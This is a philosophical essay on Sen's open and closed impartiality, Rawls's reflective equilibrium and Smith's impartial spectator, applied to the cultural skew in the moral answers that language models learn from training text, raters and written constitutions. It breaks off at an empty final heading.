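# Open impartiality: bringing moral views from other cultures into an AI system's reflection

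## Reflective equilibrium and the problem of a skewed start

Open impartiality is a standard of fairness that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew from Adam Smith. It requires people who judge what is right within their own group to also hear and weigh the judgments of people outside it. Sen's standard addresses the worry that someone who starts from the moral views of a single culture may reason carefully and still end up with the same views. The worry now extends to language models, because people ask them moral questions and their answers depend on what they were trained on.

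The usual account of careful moral reasoning is reflective equilibrium, which is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman proposed the procedure in 1954 for rules of logical inference, and John Rawls named it in 1971 (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*). In outline, a reasoner starts with the moral judgments she already holds, looks for general principles that would account for them, and adjusts both until they agree. Philosophers use the term for both the procedure and the resulting state of agreement.

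### From starting judgments to equilibrium

A doctor reads test results showing that her patient is dying, and judges that she must tell him before she tells his relatives. A colleague trained in another tradition, with the same results, would go to the family first and let them decide what the patient hears and when. The question here is how each doctor gets from a starting judgment to a settled view, and we can leave open which of them is right.

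Starting judgments can be about single cases, like this one, or quite general. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) gives the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination as examples of judgments that people hold firmly. He treats them as "provisional fixed points" that any theory of justice has to fit, though even these may have to be revised later.

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls excludes from reflective equilibrium any judgment that a person makes with hesitation, while upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain from the answer. He calls the rest considered judgments, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision.

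This filter catches an individual's lapses much better than it catches the effects of an upbringing. The doctor and her colleague are both calm, know the prognosis and gain nothing either way, so their opposite judgments both pass. Rawls grants that considered judgments may still contain "irregularities and distortions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry goes further and says that someone can meet all of Rawls's conditions, feel sure, and be grossly mistaken.

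Rawls's rule about hesitation may even make a skewed start worse. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher Carl Knight objects to it with an example involving ten cases and two rival principles, P and Q. A person holds all ten of the judgments that P implies, each with little confidence, and only one of the ten that Q implies, but with complete confidence. If she discards her unsure judgments, Q fits one of her considered judgments and P fits none, so Q wins, although P does better in nine cases out of ten. Knight would include the unsure judgments and sort through them during reflection.

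The doctor might be in this position. Suppose she also faintly feels that a dying man's wife has some claim to hear the news early and to help decide how he hears it. Nobody in her training developed that thought, so she holds it without confidence. On Rawls's rule she may drop it before reflection starts. She is most likely to hold a view in this half-formed way when her own culture never developed it.

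Rawls next looks for principles that, together with the facts of the case, would lead a person to the judgments she actually makes. He compares this to writing a grammar that captures which sentences a native speaker already recognises as well-formed. The doctor might try the principle that people have a right to learn facts about their own bodies before anyone else does. It leads to her judgment about the diagnosis, and it probably fits her views on blood tests and genetic screening.

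Then she remembers a patient who asked her to give any bad news to his daughter instead of him. She thinks she was right to do as he asked, but her principle implies that she was wrong. She can change the principle, so that people have a right to decide who learns such facts, or she can keep the principle and give up the judgment. No rule determines in advance which she should revise. When her principles and judgments agree and she knows which principles her judgments rest on, she is in reflective equilibrium. Rawls adds that this state need not be stable, because a new case may upset it.

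### Narrow and wide

If the doctor stops there, she has done something useful, but she has mostly tidied up what she already thought. Philosophers call this a narrow reflective equilibrium: the reasoner considers only principles that more or less match her existing judgments and smooths out minor irregularities. Her colleague might arrive at the principle that a family should carry the weight of an illness so that the sick person does not have to, and make it fit his other judgments just as well. Both would then be in equilibrium and still disagree. Richard Brandt, a critic of the method, complained that it amounts to "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted by Brun and colleagues). This complaint is hard to answer when it is made against the narrow form.

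Rawls's wide reflective equilibrium is more demanding. The reasoner considers every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, with the philosophical arguments for each, and her sense of justice may undergo a "radical shift" as a result. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed this idea in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979). He argues that if a moral theory consists only of judgments and principles that account for them, nobody can settle which theory to accept without privileging the judgments. He therefore adds background theories, including theories of the person, of the role of morality in society, and of how societies work. An equilibrium has to bring all of these into line with the judgments and principles.

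For the doctor, the relevant background theory might be a view of what a person is. Her principle gains support if each adult is a separate decision-maker with a life to plan, while her colleague's gains support if a person is first of all a member of a family, and illness happens to the family.

Daniels saw that the support background theories give to moral principles could be bogus, so he required the theories to make the principles more acceptable on grounds "to some degree independent" of the judgments the principles already fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example. Suppose I am convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and I adopt a principle to that effect. I then claim further support from two theories that together imply something close to my principle: that nobody should be badly off except through a genuine choice, and that nobody is ever responsible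 for their choices. If my only reason for denying responsibility is my original conviction, the two theories add no support, because I have counted that conviction twice.

By the same reasoning, the doctor cannot cite "each adult is a separate decision-maker" to support her view that patients should hear their diagnosis first if that view is her only reason for believing it. She can cite it if she believes it because of other judgments, such as those about contracts, marriage or voting.

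Some philosophers doubt that the requirement is useful. Michael DePaul thinks that anyone who invented background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method. D. W. Haslett suspects that the requirement encourages people to hold some judgments back so that they can bring them in later as fresh support. Knight replies to Haslett, and this seems right, that the requirement only forbids using a judgment twice. If a judgment supports the principle directly, the reasoner must count it there and nowhere else. Daniels also wanted to catch principles that fit a person's judgments by accident, which is a better aim than catching deliberate cheating. A scientist does something similar when she checks a generalisation against neighbouring theory to see whether it is a law or a coincidence.

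The requirement has a gap, though, when the problem is a shared culture. It separates the judgments that support the doctor's principle from those that support her theory of the person, but it places no condition on where either set came from. Her views on contracts, marriage and voting may be distinct from her view on diagnoses and still come from the same upbringing. They would then pass Daniels's test, even though they agree with one another partly because she learned them all from the same society.

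Wide reflective equilibrium solves this in principle, since "every principle" includes the colleague's, but Rawls admits that nobody can examine everything. He proposes to compare the theories that earlier moral philosophers have handed down, plus any others he happens to think of, and he says that for the purposes of his book "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count". He uses other people's opinions only to clear our own heads. This is a sensible way to write a book, but it makes the range of alternatives depend on who the author is and what he has read.

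Knight thinks a reasoner should give other people's judgments more attention than this. He argues that even someone devising principles for her own society alone should know how views vary between societies, because the variation may reveal how her own institutions have shaped what she believes. Knight also counts new experiences, not just arguments, as part of the method. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women to offset the limits of his earlier experience. The individual still makes the final decision.

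Supporters of the method disagree about how much authority the starting judgments keep once other material arrives. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, so a reasoner needs a reason to drop one. DePaul gives them no priority and allows for something like a moral conversion. Nearly everyone accepts that later judgments can override earlier ones. But on either view, a principle or theory changes the equilibrium only if the reasoner finds it convincing, and the starting culture trained the reasoner's sense of what is convincing. The doctor can therefore read her colleague's best arguments and sincerely remain unconvinced.

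Rawls raised the possibility that "the judgments from which we begin" might affect where we end up, then set it aside as beyond our reach. Philosophers have since built formal models of reflective equilibrium. In the simulations that Brun and colleagues summarise, reasoners who start with different views seldom reach the same final view, though they end up closer together than they began.

### How a language model comes by moral judgments

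A language model's moral answers also have a history, and engineers control more of it than any parent or medical school controls of a person's. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes the stages of training. First, the developers train the model on a vast amount of text, from which it learns facts and grammar along with the values and prejudices of the people who wrote it. They then train it further on a smaller set of example answers that people have chosen or written. Next, human raters rank alternative answers to the same question. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly.

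Some developers add written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a list it calls a constitution, drawn partly from the United Nations' declaration of human rights. The model criticises and revises its own draft answers using the list, and AI feedback guided by the same principles replaces much of the feedback from human raters.

Brophy, a philosopher, argues that this process is similar enough to wide reflective equilibrium for developers to learn from the comparison. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) had already proposed that a person and an AI system reflecting together use judgments, principles and background theories as a shared knowledge base. Brophy applies this scheme to the training of AI systems.

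| Part of wide reflective equilibrium | Counterpart in training, according to Brophy |
| --- | --- |
| Starting judgments | The raw training text, contradictions included, and unprompted feedback from users |
| Considered judgments | Human rankings, hand-picked example answers, first drafts of written principles |
| Principles | The constitution, and the pattern of behaviour that the model has learned |
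| Background theories | Ethical theories, law and science, but also the constitution, the reward model and the developers' standing instructions |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of rating, criticism and further training |

The constitution appears in three of the five rows: in draft among the considered judgments, as a source of principles, and as a background theory. Daniels's requirement is meant to rule out such reuse, since a document cannot independently support itself. Brophy concedes much of this. He grants that the developers supply the constitution, and that for the model it is a set of instructions rather than a theory backed by evidence. He also notes that adjustment often runs one way, because developers may hold the constitution fixed and change the model's behaviour to fit it. He attributes the real reflection to the designers, since he does not think the models endorse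 anything.

So the comparison holds better for the narrow form than for the wide one. Suppose most of the training text on terminal illness comes from the doctor's tradition, the raters grew up in that tradition, and the drafters of the constitution wrote patient autonomy into it. Each stage would then confirm the one before, and the model would tell a worried relative, fluently and consistently, that the patient must hear first. The training text is large and contradictory, so it might well include the colleague's view, but the later stages would have done little to make the model express it.

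Brophy calls this danger parochialism, and says that a model which learns from narrow feedback or a single constitution risks it. He recommends feedback from several constituencies, more than one constitution, and some measure of how far they converge. His paper makes an argument about method and presents no data, so it cannot establish that any particular model leans towards any particular culture. To find out, a researcher could put the same moral questions to a model and to samples of people in many countries, and see whose answers are closest to the model's. Even a lopsided result would show only where the model starts, because if its answers on diagnoses matched those of one population, that population might still be right.

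Suppose, though, that a model does start with the doctor's judgment and that its ratings and written principles all agree with it. Someone then adds the colleague's judgment and the theory of the person that supports it, and has the model reflect again. Can this outside material correct a skewed start?

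## Closed and open impartiality

Sen's answer starts from the procedural question of whose judgments a group has to consult before it can call its conclusions fair. In his Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas, *Objectivity and Position* (1992), he contrasted "insiders" who negotiate a settlement among themselves with an "outsider" who takes note of each of their views. His 2002 article, *Open and Closed Impartiality*, gave the contrast its present name. He developed it further in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), which Bréban and Gilardone (2020) describe as the "more extensive account" of the article's ideas.

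Sen uses the term "focal group" for the people for whom a judgment is made. Under closed impartiality, only members of the focal group take part in judging. Open impartiality also allows judgments from people outside the group, and sometimes requires them to avoid parochial bias. Neither kind allows a judge to favour himself or his friends.

Suppose the doctor's hospital wants a rule about who hears a terminal diagnosis first. Under closed impartiality, it could gather everyone the rule will govern, including patients, relatives and staff, and forbid them to argue for their own convenience. Under open impartiality, it would also have to consider what people in her colleague's tradition think of the rule, even though none of them will ever be treated there.

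Rawls is Sen's main target, but Sen criticizes only one part of Rawls's theory, the original position, which Rawls uses to derive principles of justice. Sen says explicitly that reflective equilibrium is not restricted to the members of one society.

### Why the original position is closed

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for the main institutions of their society if they did not know who in that society they were going to be. He calls this imagined situation the original position, and the ignorance the veil of ignorance. People who do not know whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill, cannot tailor the rules to favour themselves, so Rawls considers the situation fair and the principles they would choose just. As Sen summarises them in *Justice across Borders*, these principles put liberty first, giving each person as much as is compatible with the same for everyone.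 They then deal with opportunities and resources, giving priority to the worst-off.

When *A Theory of Justice* appeared, Sen assumed that everyone in the world could attend this meeting. Rawls later made clear that he meant each nation, or "people", to hold its own. The parties are citizens "born into the society in which they lead their lives", and Rawls treats their society as having no relations with any other. He admitted that this was a considerable abstraction but defended it as a way to avoid "distracting details". Sen doubts that ideas and experiences from other societies are distracting details when the subject is fairness.

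We can express his worry by writing each member's opinion on a question as *s* + *p*, where *s* is the part that everyone in the society shares and *p* is the part that comes from her own interests and temperament. The veil removes the influence of *p*, because nobody knows which *p* is hers. But *s* is the same whoever she turns out to be, so hiding her identity doesn't change it.

### Smith's spectator

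Adam Smith had proposed a different device two centuries earlier. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) he advised people to examine their conduct as they imagine a "fair and impartial spectator" would. He thought that we can judge our own feelings and motives only by stepping back from our "natural station", and that we can do so only by trying to see ourselves with other people's eyes. He also thought that strangers help more than friends do, and that we learn the most self-command from the spectator least inclined to indulge us.

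Sen reads Smith's impartial spectator as a way to examine a society's accepted conventions from a distance, as well as a check on one's own temper. He compares Rawls's contract to fair negotiation, in which only the parties have a say, and Smith's device to fair arbitration, in which any disinterested person may give a view. The comparison is inexact because Smith's spectator does not issue a ruling. Sen also distinguishes two reasons for listening to someone. A person may have a "membership entitlement" because the decision is partly hers to make, or "enlightenment relevance" because she can see something the members have missed. Rawls's original position makes room only for membership entitlement.

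Sen retells Smith's example of infanticide in ancient Athens. The Athenians accepted the practice as necessary, and even Plato and Aristotle supported it. On Sen's account, they did not know of societies that managed well without it. The case suits Sen's argument because neither self-interest nor stupidity plausibly explains Plato's mistake.

The infanticide example is also an easy case, because the outsider would mainly have contributed the fact that a city can do without infanticide. One such city is enough to refute the claim that the practice is necessary. In terms of reflective equilibrium, the outsider corrects a background theory about how societies work, and the moral judgment that depended on it loses its support. The two doctors' dispute may not be resolved this way. Each may know that hospitals elsewhere follow the other practice and cope, and still think those hospitals are wrong.

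Rawls's veil of ignorance might have led the Athenians to reject infanticide, since anyone behind it who might turn out to be the unwanted newborn has a strong reason to object. But whether they would consider that possibility depends on whether they counted newborns as members of their society, and the opinion that made infanticide acceptable may also have excluded newborns from membership.

Open impartiality does not oblige anyone to adopt the outsider's view. Sen says that opinions from elsewhere do not matter merely because they exist, and that some may be "entirely uncompelling and irrelevant". He says a different viewpoint "poses a question", which the group may dismiss after thinking about it properly. To hear her colleague, the doctor has to find out why he goes to the family first and check whether any of his reasons counts against her view. If one does, she should change her view.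 She is deferring to him if she changes it only because he comes from another culture or because disagreeing with him is awkward, and she is not hearing him if she has decided in advance that nothing he says could matter.

Sen does not expect the various spectators to agree, so he proposes to keep the comparisons on which their rankings coincide and leave the rest open. Suppose a hospital can tell the patient first, tell the family first, or tell nobody. A doctor ranks the options in that order, and her colleague swaps the top two. Their shared ranking puts telling nobody last and does not order the other two. Economists call this a partial ordering. It is enough to condemn a hospital that tells nobody, but not to decide whether the patient or the family should be told first. Similarly, Sen says, people can resolve to abolish slavery or famine without agreeing on the right income tax schedule.

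### Three charges against closed impartiality

One of Sen's charges is what he calls procedural parochialism. A closed procedure removes favouritism among the members but leaves their shared prejudices in place, because nothing in it forces a society to examine its local values. Sen is criticising the procedure, and he says it would be "preposterous" to call Rawls himself parochial.

Sen gives a more extreme example than infanticide. Before the military intervention in Afghanistan, its Taliban rulers insisted that only Islamic clerics committed to the Shariah should try Osama bin Laden. Such a court could in principle have tried him without favour or grudge. But all its judges would have accepted the same religious and ethical code, so none of them would have questioned it.

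Sen grants that some people see nothing wrong with this. Some communitarians even welcome it, since a closed court is consistent with their view that justice properly grows out of a particular community's values. The charge applies to someone like Rawls, who wants principles that do not depend on local prejudice but uses a procedure that never checks for it.

Exclusionary neglect is the charge that closed impartiality gives no say to outsiders whose lives the group's decision changes. Sen mentions the occupation of Iraq in 2003 and trade, which can affect outsiders as much as an occupation does. "There can be much vexation without representation," he writes. These outsiders have a different claim to be heard from that of a distant critic. If a country dams a river, a farmer downstream across the border should be heard because the dam affects his water, even if he has no new ideas about dams.

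Rawls answered this in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). After each people has held its own original position, representatives of the different peoples meet in another one to settle how they should treat each other. Sen objects that the peoples differ greatly in their assets and opportunities, and that many dealings across borders are not between nations. A transnational company registers and pays tax wherever it suits the business, so it does not fit a model in which one people affects another. An American feminist who wants to help women in Sudan may be moved by affinity with them as women rather than by America's sympathy for Sudan. In *Justice across Borders*, Sen adds the example of doctors, whose Hippocratic oath never depended on a national contract.

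The charge of inclusionary incoherence is that a society's choice of institutions can change the membership of the group that is supposed to be making the choice, because institutions affect who is born and who moves in or out. Sen imagines a choice between institutions A, which would lead to a population of 5 million, and institutions B, which would lead to the same 5 million people plus another million. The original position ought to include exactly the people who will belong to the society, but who they are depends on which institutions it chooses.

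| Who takes part | What they choose | Who then exists | Do the two groups match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 million | A | 5 million | No: a million participants never exist |
| 6 million | B | 6 million | Yes |
| 5 million | A | 5 million | Yes |
| 5 million | B | 6 million | No: a million people had no part in the choice |

If the 6 million would choose A and the 5 million would choose B, no choice of who attends the meeting is correct. If both groups would choose the same institutions, the meeting should include the population that those institutions would produce. The charge therefore depends on the two groups choosing differently. Sen more or less says so, accepting that the problem would be small if a society's size made no difference to how it could organise itself and if all groups had the same priorities and values, but he finds neither easy to assume. The veil does not remove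 the problem, because it makes the members of one group alike in their ignorance without giving two different groups the same values.

The problem remains if everyone in the world takes part, since the world's population also depends on what people decide. Smith's spectator avoids it because her judgment doesn't require a group of participants that matches the people who will exist. She can consider what life would be like for the extra million without being one of them. She still has to judge how many people there ought to be, which Sen calls "an ethical issue of profound complexity", but she can ask the question without contradiction.

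### How Rawls's defenders reply

Procedural parochialism matters most for the problem of a skewed start, and the argument for it can be laid out as three premises:

1. Only the members of a society take part in its original position.
2. The veil of ignorance hides what distinguishes the members from each other and leaves in place what they share.
3. No other part of Rawls's theory requires the society to examine what its members share.

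If all three are true, a society that follows Rawls's procedure has no guarantee against its own prejudices. Rawls's defenders have a reply to each.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who was Rawls's doctoral student, favours a single original position that includes everyone in the world. Sen calls one contract for the whole world population "deeply unrealistic". The philosopher Evan Riley, in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice* (2011), finds this puzzling, since the contract is hypothetical and nobody has to meet to agree on it. He adds that the idea has been useful in practice. Pogge uses a global original position to argue for a tax on extracting non-renewable resources, with the proceeds going to the world's poorest people.

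Riley has the stronger argument here. Sen says that global discussion can have influence without a global state, and it is hard to see why an imagined global contract should need one. Sen is right on a narrower point. Rawls designed the original position to choose principles for a society's basic institutions, and the world has no comparable institutions for such principles to govern. But a Rawlsian who follows Pogge gives up the first of these premises by accepting Sen's main demand, that a society's own members should not be the only judges.

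The veil hides more than my notation suggested. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also keeps the parties ignorant of their own idea of a good life and of the particular circumstances of their society. People who know so little could hardly favour their own culture on purpose. Riley argues more generally that impartiality was the whole purpose of the model. He allows that an outsider might sometimes help to block local prejudice, but calls this "an entirely contingent matter".

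These replies work for the imaginary parties, but no one has ever been in the original position. A real author with a particular upbringing works out what the parties would find reasonable, and the shared part of his opinions, *s*, can get back in through him. Riley is right that whether an outsider would catch it is contingent. This seems to be a reason to consult outsiders, since members cannot tell from the inside which of their shared views are prejudices. It is also a reason not to expect too much of outsiders.

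The most developed reply concerns the third premise. In *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (*Theoria*, 2025), Benjamin Elmore argues that Sen judges the original position apart from the rest of Rawls's theory. Rawls also relies on reflective equilibrium and on public reason, the practice of justifying political decisions with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Elmore argues that the original position, combined with these, is not a form of closed impartiality, and that parochial values need not unduly influence its results.

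Elmore and Sen agree about reflective equilibrium more than they seem to. Sen accepts that the method is unrestricted, and he expects that Rawls would have endorsed much of what Smith says about openness. If a principle from the original position conflicts with a judgment that survives reflection, Rawls allows the principle to be revised or rejected, and a foreign critic could supply the argument against it. Public reason seems to give weaker support for openness, since citizens owe public justifications to their fellow citizens, who are again the focal group.

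Sen and Elmore still disagree about whether it is enough for a theory to permit outside views. Sen wants a "procedural guarantee", a step that requires a society to examine its values from outside. Rawls's method allows that step but does not require it, and Rawls wrote that for his own book only the views of the reader and the author counted. Elmore therefore seems right that Rawls's theory can satisfy open impartiality, but Sen also seems right that someone could follow it faithfully without ever hearing from an outsider.

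Riley also responds to the charge of inclusionary incoherence. He says we can ask how the citizens now living would reason behind a veil, without giving a voice to every person who might ever exist. This removes the incoherence, because the group no longer depends on the decision. But if the present generation chooses B, the additional million people will live under institutions that others chose for them, which is exclusionary neglect of future people.

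### What a spectator's verdict lacks

Sen concedes that the contract has one advantage. In the 1992 lecture he says that an arrangement has a certain ethical force when everyone involved has agreed to it, and that this force is "clearly absent" from the spectator model. If the hospital's patients, relatives and staff had settled on a rule together, the hospital could tell a relative who later complained that he had accepted it. If a fair stranger had devised the same rule, the hospital could only tell him that the rule was a good one.

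In *Including the Unaffected*, the political theorist Michael Frazer argues for giving people with no stake in a political decision a share in making it. They have what he calls natural impartiality, because they have no interests to set aside, and courts already rely on this quality in judges and jurors. The political scientist Robert Dahl had held that people cannot justify a claim to take part in decisions that do not significantly affect their interests. Frazer replies that the people affected can consent to outsiders' involvement, as voters consent to being represented. He does not defend imposing outsiders on a group that has not welcomed them.

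Frazer values outsiders for their neutrality, though they may share every prejudice of the people they are helping, whereas Sen values them for their different experience. Sen also asks for less, since he wants the group to listen to outsiders but make the decision itself. Listening does not take away the group's self-government, so a society probably would not have to consent before one of its members could read a foreign critic and repeat what he says.

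### Which charges apply to a language model

Sen's charges concern societies and apply unevenly to language models. Procedural parochialism applies most directly. Combining human raters' rankings has an effect similar to a veil of ignorance. A rater usually has nothing to gain from whether a stranger's father is told his diagnosis before the family is, and pooling many raters tends to cancel out individual oddities, so *p* in the notation above averages away as the number of raters grows. But if all the raters come from one society, adding more of them does not change *s*.

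Unlike in Rawls's case, outsiders' opinions may already be in the training text, so the closure comes later, when developers choose who will rate the answers and who will write the principles.

Exclusionary neglect also applies to language models, which in one respect can do worse than Rawls's procedure. In the original position, people at least choose the institutions they themselves will live under. Suppose a company collects ratings from people in one country and offers the model in fifty. Most of the people receiving its moral advice then had no part in shaping it, so the procedure falls short even of closed impartiality. Recruiting raters in all fifty countries would fix that, but it would still leave out people affected only through relatives or doctors who use the model.

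Inclusionary incoherence hardly applies here, because raters exist whatever they decide, and nobody claims that a model's training is a contract whose parties must be exactly the people it governs. A weaker version of the problem might arise if a company trains its model on feedback from users. People who dislike the model's moral advice may stop using it, and those who stay would then supply the next round of feedback. The group would depend on the decision, as in Sen's example, but with the opposite result. The model would match the remaining users very well, and this would hide that others had left. Whether this happens, and how much, would have to be measured.

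Sen's concession applies here too. A developer who adds the colleague's judgment to the model's reflection may get better answers, but cannot say that people in the colleague's tradition have agreed to them. The difference between hearing and deferring still holds as well. To hear the colleague, the model would have to consider his reasons, and it might still tell the doctor that she was right. If it reversed its advice whenever a user mentioned another culture, it would be deferring.

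The developer also has to decide whether to get the colleague's judgment by asking him and others who share his tradition, or by asking the model to imagine what such a person would say. Smith said to examine our conduct as we imagine a spectator would, which seems to allow the second option. But he also wrote that this imagined spectator often needs to be "awakened" by the presence of a real one.

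## Imagined outsiders and actual ones

Asking a model to imagine the colleague is much easier than asking him, and people do something similar all the time, as when the doctor wonders how he would judge what she is about to do. Whether this counts as hearing an outsider depends on what her idea of him is based on.

### Where the imagined spectator gets its standards

*Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism* (Richardson, 2021) explains how, according to Smith, a person acquires an impartial spectator. Someone who grew up alone could not judge his own conduct at all. A child who grows up among other people notices that they judge her just as she judges them, and starts to picture how she looks to her parents, teachers and friends. She soon finds that these judges lack information and play favourites, so she imagines one who is well informed and impartial, and asks whether he could share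 her feelings. If she sobs over spilt milk, the spectator puts himself in her place, feels only mild annoyance, and concludes that she is overreacting. Smith calls this sharing of feelings sympathy, and he thinks we approve of other people's feelings when we find that we can share them.

The political theorist David Golemboski objects that a spectator with this history must be parochial. The child has corrected for her neighbours' favouritism and ignorance (*p*), but she has kept their standards of what deserves approval (*s*) because she never had any others. Someone who impartially applied the conventions of a slave-owning society would conclude that slaves ought to obey their masters. If Golemboski is right, Sen's charge against Rawls also applies to the device Sen recommends instead, and the infanticide example becomes evidence against Sen. If Smith was right about how people acquire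 a conscience, Plato and Aristotle each had an impartial spectator that did not object to infanticide, and Smith could see the mistake because he was not part of their society.

The philosopher Samuel Fleischacker, whom Richardson also discusses, gives a reason why the spectator might have to share local standards. Part of its job is to defend a person against neighbours who misjudge her. It can point out that they have the facts wrong or are favouring their friends, but they would not recognise a judgement based on a foreign code as a defence. Fleischacker allows that the spectator can criticise a local standard that rests on false information or on partiality towards one section of society. For example, some Americans might have given up their contempt for Africans if they had been better informed about them and had seen more clearly how that contempt served slave owners. But he doubts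 that information alone would usually be enough, because it does not easily change prejudiced people's minds.

A doctor's imagined spectator could probably tell her that she is siding with a patient because she likes him, but would be much less likely to suggest that patients need not always come first.

Golemboski's remedy is a conscience informed by moral pluralism. He thinks a person can deliberately study several moral outlooks, including those of other periods and of neglected minorities in her own country, and learn to recognise when a convention itself is in question. An American disputing her tax bill can go by American law, but if she is asking whether the tax system is just, she should think about why many Europeans support a larger welfare state. The spectator she imagines can then draw on what she has learned. Golemboski accepts that this works less well where many cultures share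 the same injustice.

Richardson thinks Smith's theory needs less repair than this, because conscience comes from dealing with other people, and dealing with outsiders can change it. On Golemboski's view, the doctor would need to have studied her colleague's tradition before the difficult case arose, while on Richardson's it would help more to have worked alongside him. Either way, how well someone can imagine an outsider depends on their earlier contact with real ones, or at least with their writing.

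Thunder (2020), in *Moral Parochialism and the Limits of Impartiality*, replies that even Golemboski's improved spectator fails to solve the problem, and instead shows how little impartiality can do against parochial prejudice. The doctor, for example, could now understand both outlooks and have nothing to gain from either, but her impartiality between them wouldn't tell her which to follow. She would need some other ground for choosing, and she may well find it in her upbringing.

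### The man within and the man without

Smith sometimes calls the imagined spectator the "man within" and the actual people who observe us the "man without". In *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, Bréban and Gilardone argue that Sen's spectators resemble the man without, although Sen presents them as Smith's impartial spectator. Smith wanted to explain how one person judges her own conduct, whereas Sen wants a procedure for group decisions, and his spectators are real people who join the discussion. They may be wrong or even unjust, but they are useful because their experiences and prejudices differ from the group's. Sen wants them to be as numerous and as varied as possible.

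Smith usually considered the man within the better judge, because he knows our motives. The doctor knows that she spoke to the patient first because he had asked her to, but a bystander might not know this. Wealth or power may also sway the man without. But Smith thought that the man within becomes unreliable when we are alone or among indulgent friends, and he saw the same thing happen to countries at war. Every citizen shares the anger of his fellow citizens, so everyone he might consult agrees with him. Only the neutral nations are impartial, and they are too far away for him to care what they think. Each side therefore breaks the laws of nations without feeling shame at home. Bréban and Gilardone infer, though Smith does not say so, that the warring nations might become more impartial if they could talk to neutral ones.

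Talking to outsiders may not change anyone's mind. Ian Shapiro, reviewing *The Idea of Justice*, asked why people would revise their beliefs after hearing distant voices when neither self-interest nor any institution pushes them to. Fraser (2012), in *Distant voices*, similarly questions whether people are capable of what the impartial spectator demands of them and whether the device would work on a real problem like infanticide. He also finds Sen ambivalent between essentialism and cultural relativism (roughly, between values that belong to all human beings and values that hold only within a culture). Fraser concludes that Sen gives too little basis for challenging entrenched beliefs, which may continue side by side "in a limbo of fragile co-existence". The two doctors could easily end up like this, with each regarding the other's practice as a custom of the other's culture.

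Bréban and Gilardone answer Shapiro with Smith's idea of sympathy, which Sen left out. The colleague imagines being in the doctor's situation and also imagines how her own situation looks to him. If she finds that she can share his reaction, her view has already changed, without bribery or compulsion. Smith's example is a person in distress who calms down when a friend comes in, because she starts to see her trouble as the friend sees it. The effect is stronger when the spectator is less connected to her. Bréban and Gilardone do not claim that sympathy leads to the right moral rules, since Smith thought it could also corrupt our moral sentiments.

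This explains how an outsider *could* change the doctor's mind, which is most of what Shapiro asked for. It provides less of what Fraser asked for, because the doctor may put herself in her colleague's place and still not share his reaction. She could also go through the whole process with an imagined colleague, but he would react as she expects, and she might be mistaken about him.

### Spectators who already exist

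Michael Frazer, who defended giving unaffected people a share in political decisions, complains in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality* (2016) that philosophers, including Sen, have neglected real spectators and turned Smith's spectator into a figure in a thought experiment. This conflicts with Bréban and Gilardone's reading. Sen's writing gives some support to both readings, since he insists on "real spectators" but also recommends imagining how our choices would look to other people.

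Frazer calls someone a party to a conflict if her own interests are at stake, and a spectator if they are not. He contrasts natural impartiality with artificial impartiality, which a person aims for when she has a reason to favour one side and tries to judge as if she had none. Nobody with a stake can be completely impartial by nature. Spectators can also fail to be impartial, as parents do when their children fight, but some methods that help spectators do not work for parties. An orchestra can have candidates play behind a curtain and a journal can hide authors' names from reviewers, but a party cannot hide from herself who she is.

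Frazer also argues that people imagine an impartial view better when they can consult someone who actually has one. As evidence, he cites a 2009 speed-dating study by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Undergraduates more accurately predicted how they would feel about a date when they knew how an acquaintance had felt about the same person than when they had an extensive profile. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that borrowing someone else's reaction avoids the errors people make when they simulate their own. Frazer knew of no study that tested whether this holds for impartial judgment.

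If this finding also holds for moral judgment, asking outsiders would be better than imagining their views, at least for removing favouritism. Frazer expects asking to work even better there, because impartial judgments should depend less on individual quirks than romantic tastes do. But an acquaintance is a good guide to how a student will feel partly because the two are alike, and that likeness is a disadvantage when the problem is a shared culture.

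Frazer wants neutrality and Sen wants different experience, so the hospital would look for different people depending on whose view it followed. It would have to check that Frazer's candidates had no stake in the rule, because each side has an incentive to present its allies as neutral. The colleague may have spent his career defending his own practice, so he could be a poor choice for Frazer, though he would be a good one for Sen.

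### A machine as the spectator

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, proposes that an artificial agent could help play the spectator's role. He starts from the complaints that the imagined spectator inherits its society's biases, that nobody has a clear procedure for consulting it, and that nobody can tell in advance whether its advice is justified. A model trained on the circumstances of many different populations might draw on more knowledge than any individual's spectator. People also know how to ask a machine a question, although they would have to understand the reasons for its answers well enough to challenge them. Tomczak wants the machine to supplement a person's judgment, with the person remaining responsible.

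He acknowledges several of the difficulties. A machine that knew only the user's own society could create a feedback loop, repeating her prejudices back to her and strengthening them. Even if it explained itself fully, she might be unable to tell whether its judgment or her own was better justified. And since sympathy requires understanding emotion, he thinks a real artificial spectator would have to be much more than the machine-learning models he was writing about.

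Another weakness of the proposal is that Tomczak expects people to turn to the machine when they know their own judgment is deficient, but a parochial view doesn't feel deficient to the person who holds it. The doctor has no reason to ask for a second opinion on whether patients should hear first. An artificial spectator would have to raise the colleague's view unprompted, and its developers would have to decide when.

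### The view from everywhere

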